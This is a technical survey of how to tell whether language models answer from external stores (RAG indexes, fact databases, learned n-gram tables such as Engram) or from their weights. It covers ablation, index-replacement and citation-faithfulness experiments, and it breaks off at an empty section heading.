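# Whether language models rely on external memory or on knowledge stored in their weights

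## What it means for a model to rely on an external store

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot answers questions in the same way. When asked for the capital of Germany, it outputs "Berlin" because training has made that token very likely after those words.

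A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn input into probabilities, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The weights come to store facts because storing them improves the model's predictions. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone are usually called parametric knowledge.

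Many systems add an external store, a collection of facts or texts that is separate from the model's main weights and that the system consults while it answers. The store can be company documents, a database or a very large table of numbers. A right answer can then come from either the store or the weights, and since the same fact is often in both, the answer alone doesn't show which one it came from.

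### How facts get into the weights

The process is easiest to observe with facts that no model could have been trained on before. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented people, gave each a unique name and six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city), and generated short biographies from sentence templates. They trained a small model, with 8 layers and 44 million parameters (weights), to predict the next token of these biographies. For each person, they held back some templates for testing, so the model could not predict correctly just by reproducing a memorized sentence.

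Learning went through three phases. The model first picked up general statistics, such as how common each city is. Its performance then plateaued, for longer when there were more people to learn about. Finally, it started to link particular names to particular attributes. During the plateau, the model was forming the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position where it has to produce the attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

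In the account of recall that Zucchet and colleagues take from earlier work, an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name together. The feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, then act much like a database, taking the name as a key and returning what the model has learned about the person. A late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. This account may be too simple. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports experiments in which removing most of the feed-forward neurons under study hardly changed the predictions, and suspects that attention weights also hold a good part of the knowledge.

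A model can store a fact in its weights more or less strongly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each time a model encounters a fact in training, the probability it gives that fact rises a little, and later forgetting reduces the gain. Learning new facts can also weaken old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues then trained their model on new people, it quickly lost some of what it had learned about the earlier ones.

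A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites a calculation that a model would need around a trillion parameters, and a hundred passes over the data, to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Weights are least reliable for obscure and recent facts, which is a large part of why people add an external store.

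### Passages in the prompt

The most familiar kind of store is a searchable collection of text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name.

The first step is indexing. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network turned each chunk $z$ into a vector $d(z)$, a list of numbers arranged so that a question and a passage that answers it lie close together. Next comes the search. A second network turns the question $x$ into a vector $q(x)$, and the system scores each passage by the inner product of the two:

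$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z)^\top q(x)\big)$$

It keeps only the best few passages, five or ten during training. The last step is reading. A language model, here one with 400 million parameters, receives the question joined to a passage and writes an answer $y$. In one version of the system the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

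An answer scores higher when several well-matched passages support it. Most later systems skip the sum over passages and put all the passages into one prompt.

The last factor, $p(y \mid x, z)$, makes it hard to tell where an answer came from, because the model computes it with all its weights, which still hold everything it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues called the index "non-parametric memory" and the weights "parametric memory", and they saw both contribute to answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure what the weights supplied.

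When the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved passage strongly influenced the start of the title, but after that it no longer mattered which passage the model had. The same language model finished the title without any retrieval when given only "The Sun", so the store helped start the title and the weights supplied the rest.

### A database the model queries while it writes

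RAG usually retrieves its material before the answer begins, but a model can also look up a single value in the middle of a sentence. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes models built to do this with a database of 54.6 million facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value. When such a model is writing about Napoleon and reaches his birth date, it produces a special token and then a query of the form lookup(Napoleon, birth date). The software finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value into the text, and the model continues from there.

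The software matches the query to stored entries approximately, by similarity of meaning, and rejects anything below a threshold, so a lookup can fail or return a similar but wrong entry even when the right one exists. The model receives a name or a date instead of a hundred words of prose, which makes it much easier to see what the store contributed. Zhao and colleagues trained these models from the start to look facts up rather than memorise them.

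### A learned table inside the network

The remaining kind of store is a memory layer, a large learned table inside the network that holds no text. The model reads only a few of the table's entries for each token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) described an efficient version, and Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, enlarged it to 128 billion parameters.

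Each entry has a key and a value, both of them vectors. At a given token the network computes a query vector $q$, compares it with the keys $K$, and keeps the set $I$ of the $k$ best matches. It then returns a weighted mix of their values:

$$I = \text{top-}k(Kq), \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I q), \qquad y = s V_I$$

The result $y$ replaces the output of an ordinary feed-forward layer. Comparing the query with every key would take too long, so the design splits each key into halves. Two lists of about 8,000 half-keys are enough to address 64 million entries. With a table of that size, a model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters came close on factual questions to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times as much computation.

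Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, retrieves vectors from a table. In the version introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a hash function, which is a fixed formula, converts the last two or three tokens of the text into row numbers. The network's state does not affect which rows are retrieved. The network then compares the retrieved vector with its current state to compute a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the vector. If the vector and the state clash, the gate goes towards zero. The model can therefore look something up and then not use it, so a record of lookups does not show reliance.

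Some released models already have such tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's gate values when it was asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, a little-known novel by Anthony Burgess. The gate value was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When they set the whole table to zero, accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, fell by 36.8 points from 52.39. The model still answered in well-formed sentences but got the facts wrong.

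### In what sense each store is external

A text index is external in the plainest sense. A person can read a passage in it, correct a name, and use the same index with a different language model. The same is true of a database of entities and values.

A learned table is external in a weaker sense. It is separate, and software can find its entries. Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters from the graphics processors to the computer's ordinary memory and lost less than 3% in speed. But training produced every number in the table. As *TF-Engram* (2026) points out, RAG gives the model raw text, whereas an Engram table injects vectors that have to fit one particular model's internal representations.

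The table also has no row for the museum's director. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each of two modules reads 24 rows at every token position, one for each of eight hash functions at each of three phrase lengths. Unrelated phrases can share a row. To change the director's name, someone would have to compute new numbers for many rows, which could affect other outputs that depend on them. That is much closer to editing weights than to editing a file. It still makes sense to count the table as a store, because an experimenter can disable it and leave the rest of the model running.

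Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, note that researchers disagree about whether to call the documents in a RAG system external memory or contextual memory, meaning material in the model's current input. The confusion arises because a passage sits in the index, and after a successful search a copy of it also sits in the prompt. The two need separate names because the index can contain the right entry without that entry ever reaching the model. This is a retrieval failure, and it leaves the model no chance to use the entry.

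### Agreeing with the store and being governed by it

An answer agrees with the store if it matches what the store holds, whatever produced it. The store governs an answer if changing the store's entry changes the answer and deleting the entry makes the model lose it. Comparing an answer with the entry once is enough to establish agreement. However many answers match, they can't show whether the store governs them, because that depends on what the model would answer if the store were different.

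In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that receives a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may already have had the answer and found a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. Because the output is identical in both cases, they consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

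Researchers tested the citations of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG. They took fragments of two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin", from its cited answers, pasted each one into a document where it did not belong, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited the first time. This is good evidence that the model attaches citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answers came from, since a model could use the right document and still cite the wrong one.

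An invented example shows what a more direct test looks like. Ruth Havel directs the Varnby Clock Museum. Her name is in a question-answering system's text index, and it also appeared often enough in the training data to be stored in the weights. When asked who runs the museum, one model takes its answer entirely from the index and another entirely from its weights.

| State of the store | Store-governed model | Weight-governed model |
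|---|---|---|
| Entry intact (Ruth Havel) | Ruth Havel | Ruth Havel |
| Entry changed to Peter Lund | Peter Lund | Ruth Havel |
| Entry deleted | No name, or a wrong one | Ruth Havel |
| Entry intact, but the search cannot reach it | No name, or a wrong one | Ruth Havel |

While the entry is intact, the two models give the same answer. Asking about a thousand other museums would not distinguish them either, as long as the store and the weights agree on all of them. Their answers differ only once somebody alters the store.

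Peter Lund is a counterfactual entry, a fact that an experimenter deliberately alters in the store to see whether the model follows it. If the passage naming Lund reaches the model and it still answers "Ruth Havel", that is an override, meaning that the model answered from its weights despite receiving the store's entry. If the search had failed after the edit, the answer would also have been "Ruth Havel", but it would not have shown which source the model favors when the two conflict. Only a retrieval trace, a log of the entries returned for that answer, can distinguish these cases. Telling a deleted entry from an unreachable one requires checking the store itself, because the search returns neither.

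Real systems often fit neither column. A model may answer "Peter Lund" when it is given the altered passage and go back to "Ruth Havel" when it is given no passage. A tester would conclude that the answer comes from the store after only editing entries, but from the weights after only deleting them. By the definition above, the store does not govern the answer, because the model still gives it after the entry is deleted. Parametric leakage is when a model still gives a deleted fact that it can no longer look up.

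The store may still have played a part in the original answer, since the store and the weights were each sufficient to produce it. Wallat and colleagues allow that a model that used a cited document faithfully may repeat the same statement from its own memory after the document is changed. Deletion therefore shows that the weights are enough to produce "Ruth Havel", but not that they produced it the first time. For most practical purposes, people need to know whether the weights are enough, though establishing this for a whole system takes many facts and proper controls.

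### Why the difference matters

Suppose Ruth Havel retires. If the store determines the system's answer, one person can correct it by editing one line. If the weights determine it, the system will keep naming her until somebody edits the weights or retrains the model at considerable cost. The store may also work poorly for facts about who holds a post. Augenstein reports that models' answers were harder to change with new text for facts that change over time than for facts that never change, even though the changing facts are the ones that need updating.

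Whether a model relies on its external store matters more when the data is private. If Havel asks the operator to remove her home address, the operator can delete the file, and European data protection law may entitle her to that. The conference of German data protection authorities, DSK (2025), examined how that law's principles apply to RAG systems. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the authorities concluded that RAG can help compliance significantly, although the added documents contain personal data of their own, which may be sent to outside parties. RAG helps with erasure only to the extent that the store, rather than the weights, determines the model's answers. Deleting the file does not remove an address that the weights also hold, and a check before the deletion could not have revealed this problem even if every answer matched its document.

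Whether a model relies on an external store also affects who controls what it tells people. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes external memory as something that people and programs can write and update outside the model, and that oversight mechanisms can inspect and constrain. This is true of the store whether or not the model follows it. If the model does follow it, anyone who can write to the store controls the answers, including an intruder with a stolen password. Otherwise, the company that trained the model keeps control, and the organisation that maintains the documents may never notice that its corrections have no effect.

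## Switching the memory off

The simplest experiment on an external store is to run the same system with and without the store and compare the results. Engineers call this an ablation, a test that disables one part of a system to see what effect that has. If a question-answering system names 80% of museum directors correctly with its index and 30% without it, the system needed the index for many of those answers. This test is less precise than deleting only Ruth Havel's entry, because it removes the whole store. But it doesn't require knowing which entry matters, so it also works on learned tables that have no readable entries.

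Many of these comparisons measure how well a model predicts text, and the usual measure is perplexity. Take a text of $N$ tokens that the model did not train on, and look up the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ that the model gave to each token that really came next. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

The quantity inside the exponential is the model's average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The model predicts each token from the real preceding text, not from its own earlier output.

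### A store with a fixed share of the prediction

In one early design, the store's share of each prediction is a number that the designer sets. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model over a large text. At each position they saved the network's vector for the preceding words as a key, and the token that followed as its value. To predict the next token of a new text, their system (kNN-LM, for "k nearest neighbours") finds the saved keys closest to the current vector. It turns the tokens stored with them into a probability distribution $p_{\text{kNN}}$, in which closer neighbours count for more, and mixes this with the model's own prediction:

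$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero switches the store off. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the store lowered perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79. All the neighbours in the store came from text the model had already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues found the store most useful for rare patterns such as facts, which fits the earlier evidence that weights hold obscure facts poorly.

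Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the system in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* and found that the best value of $\lambda$ was 0.118. Suppose that every neighbour has "Lund" as its next token, while the weights give "Havel" a probability of 0.9 and "Lund" 0.01. The mixture then gives "Havel" 0.79 and "Lund" 0.13. If the weights instead give no name more than 0.1, the mixture favours "Lund" with the same $\lambda$. The source that decides a particular answer therefore depends on how strongly the weights favour one name, as well as on $\lambda$.

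Two later papers cast doubt on what the perplexity gain means. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that replacing the store with a second language model of the same architecture, trained from a different random starting point, lowered perplexity more than the store did, even though the second model had no stored text to consult. Averaging two imperfect predictors often helps because some of their errors cancel out. The researchers did not conclude that a second model could replace the store, since the two gains might add up. But their result means that better predictions with a store are only weak evidence that the stored content caused the improvement.

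The other paper, *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), reports that methods of this kind can make a model's generated text worse even though they lower perplexity. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, but when it writes freely it builds on its own earlier output, so its errors can accumulate.

### RETRO and the question of copying

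Borgeaud and colleagues built a system called RETRO that lets the network process retrieved text before it makes a prediction. Its database held up to 1.75 trillion tokens, cut into chunks of 64. BERT, an older language model whose weights stayed fixed, turned each chunk into a vector. RETRO also divides the text it is working on into chunks of 64 tokens. At the end of each one, it retrieves the most similar chunks from the database, together with the 64 tokens that followed each of them in the original document. It can use this material to predict the next chunk. RETRO predicts the first chunk of a text without retrieval because it has no earlier chunk to search with.

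A small network encodes the retrieved tokens as vectors, and the main network reads them through cross-attention. Ordinary attention lets each position in a text take a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Cross-attention does the same with the positions of another text, here the retrieved passages. If $h$ is the network's state at one position and the rows of $Y$ are the encoded passage tokens, then

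$$\text{CA}(h, Y) = \text{softmax}(Y K Q^\top h)\, Y V$$

where $K$, $Q$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The softmax gives each retrieved token a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the network adds the resulting mixture to its state. Only every third layer does this, starting with the sixth.

Skipping the layers that read retrieved text turns RETRO into an ordinary language model, called RETRO[OFF]. Borgeaud and colleagues found that it predicted text about as well as models trained without retrieval. This check is useful because if skipping the layers damaged the model in general, retrieval would look more important than it is.

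Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO[OFF] invented dialogue in which Francisco kept repeating "Approach me not". With retrieval on, the model found the play in its database and continued with Shakespeare's actual lines. After further training on Natural Questions, the version with 7.5 billion parameters answered 45.5% of questions correctly with retrieved passages. A similar model without passages answered 30.4% correctly, about two thirds as many.

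The *Hamlet* continuation is plain copying, and much of the improvement in perplexity probably was too. On WikiText-103, the model's perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia, and 3.92 when it searched the full database. Borgeaud and colleagues attributed the 3.92 partly to pieces of the test articles that had survived their attempts to remove duplicates. To see whether retrieval helped beyond copying, they sorted the test chunks by the longest run of tokens each shared with its retrieved neighbours. Retrieval still helped on chunks whose longest shared run was under eight tokens. They took this as a sign that RETRO could combine retrieved text with what it had learned, rather than only copy it.

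Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, saw a gap in this argument. If seven of a chunk's 64 tokens match a retrieved passage, the whole improvement could come from those seven, and an average over the chunk would hide it. They built their own RETRO, with a database of 52 billion tokens, and compared its loss with retrieval on and off. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, 42% on computer code and only 3% on Wikipedia.

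Then they sorted individual tokens into buckets, numbered by the length of the matching run that ends with each token. Suppose the retrieved passage has "the Varnby Clock Museum opened in May" and the test text has "the Varnby Clock Museum closed in winter". If each word counts as one token, "Museum" goes into bucket 4, because it and the three tokens before it appear together in the passage. "Closed" goes into bucket 0, because it doesn't appear in the passage. "In" goes into bucket 1, because the passage contains "in" but not "closed in".

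For each token, Norlund and colleagues subtracted the loss with retrieval on from the loss with it off:

$$\Delta L_i = L_i^{\text{OFF}} - L_i^{\text{ON}}$$

Nearly all the improvement was in buckets 1 and above. In bucket 0, retrieval helped on some tokens and hurt on others, and the total was slightly negative. In buckets 3 and above, it almost never hurt. With retrieval on, the average loss in bucket 5 was 6% of the average loss in bucket 0.

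This is strong evidence that most of the gain came from copying, though it doesn't rule out other sources. The sorting uses the actual next token. If the passage leads the model to predict "opened" and the next token is "closed", the model is penalised, and the penalty counts in bucket 0, where it could cancel out subtler real gains. The model was also small, and RETRO[OFF] had been trained with retrieval, so its weights may hold less than those of a model that never had a database. Norlund and colleagues acknowledged this last point but lacked the resources to train a separate model. They relied on the earlier finding that the two kinds of model perform almost equally.

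In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) asked which kind of similarity between a chunk of text and its retrieved neighbours predicts how much retrieval lowers perplexity. For each chunk, they measured the drop in perplexity, the number of tokens shared with the neighbours, and the closeness in meaning as measured by their vectors.

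| Pair of measurements | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Linear correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens and gain from retrieval | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Closeness of vectors and gain from retrieval | 0.328 | 0.134 |
| Closeness of vectors and shared tokens | 0.464 | 0.515 |

Shared tokens predicted the gain better. But passages that are close in meaning also tend to share words, as the last row shows, so correlations alone can't fully separate the two explanations. Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the trained model and replacing only the search method. They used BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Perplexity was 14.00 with retrieval off, 10.87 with the original search and 8.95 with BM25. The weights were identical in all three runs, so the difference between the last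 two must come from the passages the model received.

Critics used the copying result against the claim that RETRO generalises from what it retrieves. But copying is useful if the store is meant to determine the answers, because a model that copies "Ruth Havel" from a passage will probably copy "Peter Lund" if the name in the passage is changed. However, the evidence comes from predicting text, and neither re-analysis tested whether RETRO follows a passage that contradicts something it has learned.

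### How Engram looks up a phrase

A learned table contains no text to compare with the output, so researchers cannot sort tokens by overlap. Switching the table off is one of the few tests available. The best-studied case is Engram, the DeepSeek design in which a hash function uses the last few tokens to pick table rows.

A run of $n$ consecutive tokens is called an n-gram. At each position $t$, Engram looks up the 2-gram and the 3-gram that end there. It first treats tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters as the same token, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. There are still far too many possible n-grams to give each its own row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each length, and each picks a row from its own table. With $g_{t,n}$ for the n-gram, $\varphi_{n,k}$ for hash function number $k$ and $E_{n,k}$ for its table, the lookup is

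$$z = \varphi_{n,k}(g_{t,n}), \qquad e_{t,n,k} = E_{n,k}[z]$$

Two phrases that share a row in one table will probably get different rows in the other seven. Engram joins the sixteen rows into one long vector $e_t$.

The rest of the text comes in only with the gate. Engram computes it from this vector and the network's current state $h_t$, which by then carries information from earlier in the text:

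$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)^\top\, \text{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t$$

Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the length of the state vector, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The network adds the output to its state, after a small smoothing step that some later versions leave out. The gate can vary a lot for one phrase. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Chen and colleagues found that the squared gate values for a row read at "a good" were more than fifty times larger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

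### What Engram's model lost without its table

Cheng and colleagues tested a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in Engram tables. While the model answered questions, they set the tables' output to zero and changed nothing else. On factual benchmarks, the model kept 29 to 44% of its original score, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the prompt contains a passage with the answer, it kept 81 to 93%. They concluded that the tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge, and that it reads passages mostly with its attention layers.

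The contrast between the two kinds of task is more informative than either figure alone, because reading comprehension should also have suffered badly if removing the tables had simply damaged the network. But Cheng and colleagues warned that suppressing the tables creates a "training-inference inconsistency". The model never ran without its tables during training, so some errors may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from missing facts. The researchers therefore focused on the two kinds of task at the extremes, where they judged the signal clearest.

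In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues also trained a comparison model of the same total size on the same data, with more ordinary parameters in place of the tables. It scored 48.8 on TriviaQA against 50.7 for the Engram model, and 19.2 against 19.4 on PopQA, so it learned almost as many of these facts in its ordinary weights. The 29% therefore reflects where training put the facts in one particular model, not how much that model would have known if it had never had a table.

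### The same test on released models

At first, other researchers could not repeat the experiment because DeepSeek had not released the weights. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, had to imitate Engram's workload on a different model. DeepSeek has since released the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, and other companies have released models with n-gram tables. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in such tables and 125 billion in the rest of the model, according to the Qwen Team (2026) in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The Qwen Team also found that larger tables kept lowering the loss after benchmark accuracy had stopped improving, so here too, better text prediction doesn't reliably mean that a model can answer more questions.

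Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to compress these tables in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*. As a baseline, they made every lookup return zero in three models, including LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31 billion parameters in its tables. The scores below run from 0 to 100, first with the tables working and then with them removed.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
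|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 87.9 → 75.0 | 82.3 → 73.4 | 68.5 → 31.2 |
| SQuAD (answer is in a given passage) | 89.4 → 88.7 | 95.3 → 94.8 | 87.4 → 78.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

With its memory switched off, DeepSeek's model loses more than half its score on obscure facts and almost nothing on arithmetic or reading comprehension, much as in the original Engram test. Qwen's model loses less on facts, presumably because it stores more of them in its other weights.

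The results for LongCat-Flash-Lite show a limit of this method. With the tables' vectors replaced by zeros, the model could still pull short answers out of a passage fairly well, but its performance in mathematics collapsed. Its English score on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with four options, fell from 96.4 to 23.8, about what guessing would give. The rest of the network had most likely come to depend on the vectors for ordinary processing, so removing them disrupted much more than recall. That explains the collapse in mathematics far better than the idea that the tables store solutions to school problems. The model's drop on PopQA is therefore weak evidence about where its facts are stored, although without the mathematics and multiple-choice scores it would have looked like good evidence that they were in the tables.

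The size of a drop also depends on how researchers run the benchmark. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the same DeepSeek tables, the model kept about 30% of its PopQA score, compared with 47% in Han and colleagues' test. Both experiments show heavy dependence, but this kind of test is too imprecise to support a statement such as "the table supplies 70% of the model's obscure facts."

Damaging the table slightly avoids some of these problems, because the network stays closer to the state it trained in. Chen and colleagues stored each of the table's numbers in only about one bit. PopQA accuracy fell by only 3.87 points overall, but by 6.24 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.51 on the most popular. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the model now named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess.

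They then tested the two uses of each retrieved vector separately. Accuracy did not fall when they used the coarse numbers only to compute the gates, but it fell by 4.03 points when they used them only for the content that passes through the gates. In the second test, the model looked up the same rows and opened its gates by almost the same amounts, so the errors came from what the rows contained. This is better evidence that the content matters than switching the memory off completely can give, although it doesn't connect any single fact to any single row.

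### What the difference between on and off can establish

A large drop shows that the system depends on the module, but not that it follows the content of a particular entry. Suppose a model names Ruth Havel when its index is on and gives no name when the index is off. It may have taken her name from the passage, or the passage may have mentioned only the museum's town and its collection of clocks, which was enough for the model to recall a name already stored in its weights. If the entry were edited to name Peter Lund, the model would change its answer in the first case but not in the second.

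A retrieved passage can help a model in a general way by keeping it on topic. When generating text about beavers, RETRO mostly stayed on the subject with retrieval but soon drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos without it. Similarly, the presence of notes can help an agent even when it doesn't use their content. To find out whether the content determines the answer, an experimenter has to change the content while keeping the memory module running. In a learned table, that means editing shared rows.

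If accuracy doesn't drop when the memory is switched off, the model may be ignoring the store, or the store and the weights may hold the same fact, so that either is enough. Han and colleagues' results for DeepSeek's model suggest how common this overlap is. They split PopQA into five groups by how well known the subject is. Without the tables, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 13.3% on the least-known group, but only from 68.3% to 52.0% on the best-known group. The model could still answer most of the questions about well-known subjects that it had got right with the tables, but that doesn't tell us whether it used them when they were available.

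Someone who wants to delete a fact can still use an on/off test to check, with almost no effort, whether the weights alone can produce it. The test is more convincing for models trained to look facts up in a database, because their training is already designed to keep those facts out of the weights.

Benchmark totals can hide much of the effect of switching the memory off. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with its store and 50 without it, the store may have supplied ten correct answers and changed nothing else. Or it may have supplied thirty and caused errors on twenty questions that the weights alone would have got right, for instance by retrieving a passage about the wrong museum. Removing the store lowers the score by ten points in both cases, although the second system relies on its store far more. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need a record of each answer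 with and without the store, and of what the search returned when the store caused an error.

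## Replacing the contents of a text index

Experimenters can test whether the contents of a text index determine the answers by replacing the whole index while keeping the search and the model the same. Most facts are the same in any two indexes, so they build indexes from two dates and ask only about things that changed in between.

### World leaders in two copies of Wikipedia

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues replaced the text index of the original RAG system without changing its weights. They used copies of Wikipedia from December 2016 and December 2018 as the indexes, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between those dates.

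| Index | Answer names the 2016 leader | Answer names the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

For most offices, the name changed with the index. The 12% and the 4% amount to about ten offices and three. The language model's weights may have supplied those names, since it was trained on a great deal of text before it was given an index. The names could also have come from the mismatched index. A 2018 article about a country often mentions its previous president, and a 2016 article can name a future one. By December 2016, for example, Wikipedia already described Donald Trump as president-elect. Articles name former leaders more often than future ones, which fits the gap between 12% and 4%. Lewis and colleagues did not report a run without an index on these questions, so the cause is unknown.

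With either index, at least a fifth of the answers named neither leader. Some of these were probably retrieval failures, but accuracy figures alone can't show how many.

### Following the index forward and backward

In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version of the experiment on a system of the same name, which combines a retriever with an 11-billion-parameter language model. They collected fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020. For instance, the answer to "Theo Walcott plays for ___" was Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They trained one copy of Atlas on 248 such questions with the 2017 answers and a 2017 Wikipedia index, and another on the 2020 answers. Then they tested each copy with each index on 806 other questions.

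For comparison, they gave the same training to T5, a language model of the same size with no index. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the 2017 and 2020 answers. T5's figures repeat because changing the index can't affect T5.

| Training answers | Index at test | Atlas gives 2017 answer | Atlas gives 2020 answer | T5 gives 2017 answer | T5 gives 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
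| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

When the copy trained on 2017 answers received the 2020 index, it gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. Its weights could hardly have supplied those answers, since T5 got only 3.6% of them right even after training on 2020 answers, probably because its original training text predated 2020.

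A model could pass this forward test but still fall back on its weights when the index is older than what it has learned. The backward test checks for this by giving a model trained on 2020 answers a 2017 index. Atlas passed both tests, following the index about equally well in each. A general preference for newer facts would have helped in the forward test and hurt in the backward one, and a strong preference for the answers seen in training would have lowered both scores. The backward direction also has a practical use, for example when somebody restores an earlier version of a page after a mistaken edit.

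Training still had some effect. With the 2020 index, Atlas gave the outdated 2017 answer 10.2% of the time if it had trained on 2017 answers, and 3.5% of the time if it had trained on 2020 answers. Both copies could search the same text, so the gap must come from a difference in training. The weights may have absorbed some 2017 facts, or the model may have learned to pick a player's earlier club when an article lists several. T5 is an imperfect control because Atlas's weights had been trained further, together with the retriever. Running Atlas without an index would have been better.

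Izacard and colleagues concluded that Atlas can follow its index faithfully, and the evidence for this system is strong. But Atlas probably learned to rely on its index because, during training, the index agreed with the answers that counted as correct. A general-purpose chatbot connected to a company's documents may not have had such training.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. On Natural Questions, where most answers do not change from year to year, Atlas scored 64.0% with a Wikipedia copy from December 2018, close to when the questions were collected, and 59.6% with one from December 2021. The researchers retrained the system for each copy, so the index was not the only thing that changed, but the small gap shows that an average over ordinary questions would reveal little about the effect of replacing the index.

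### Old and new pages in the same index

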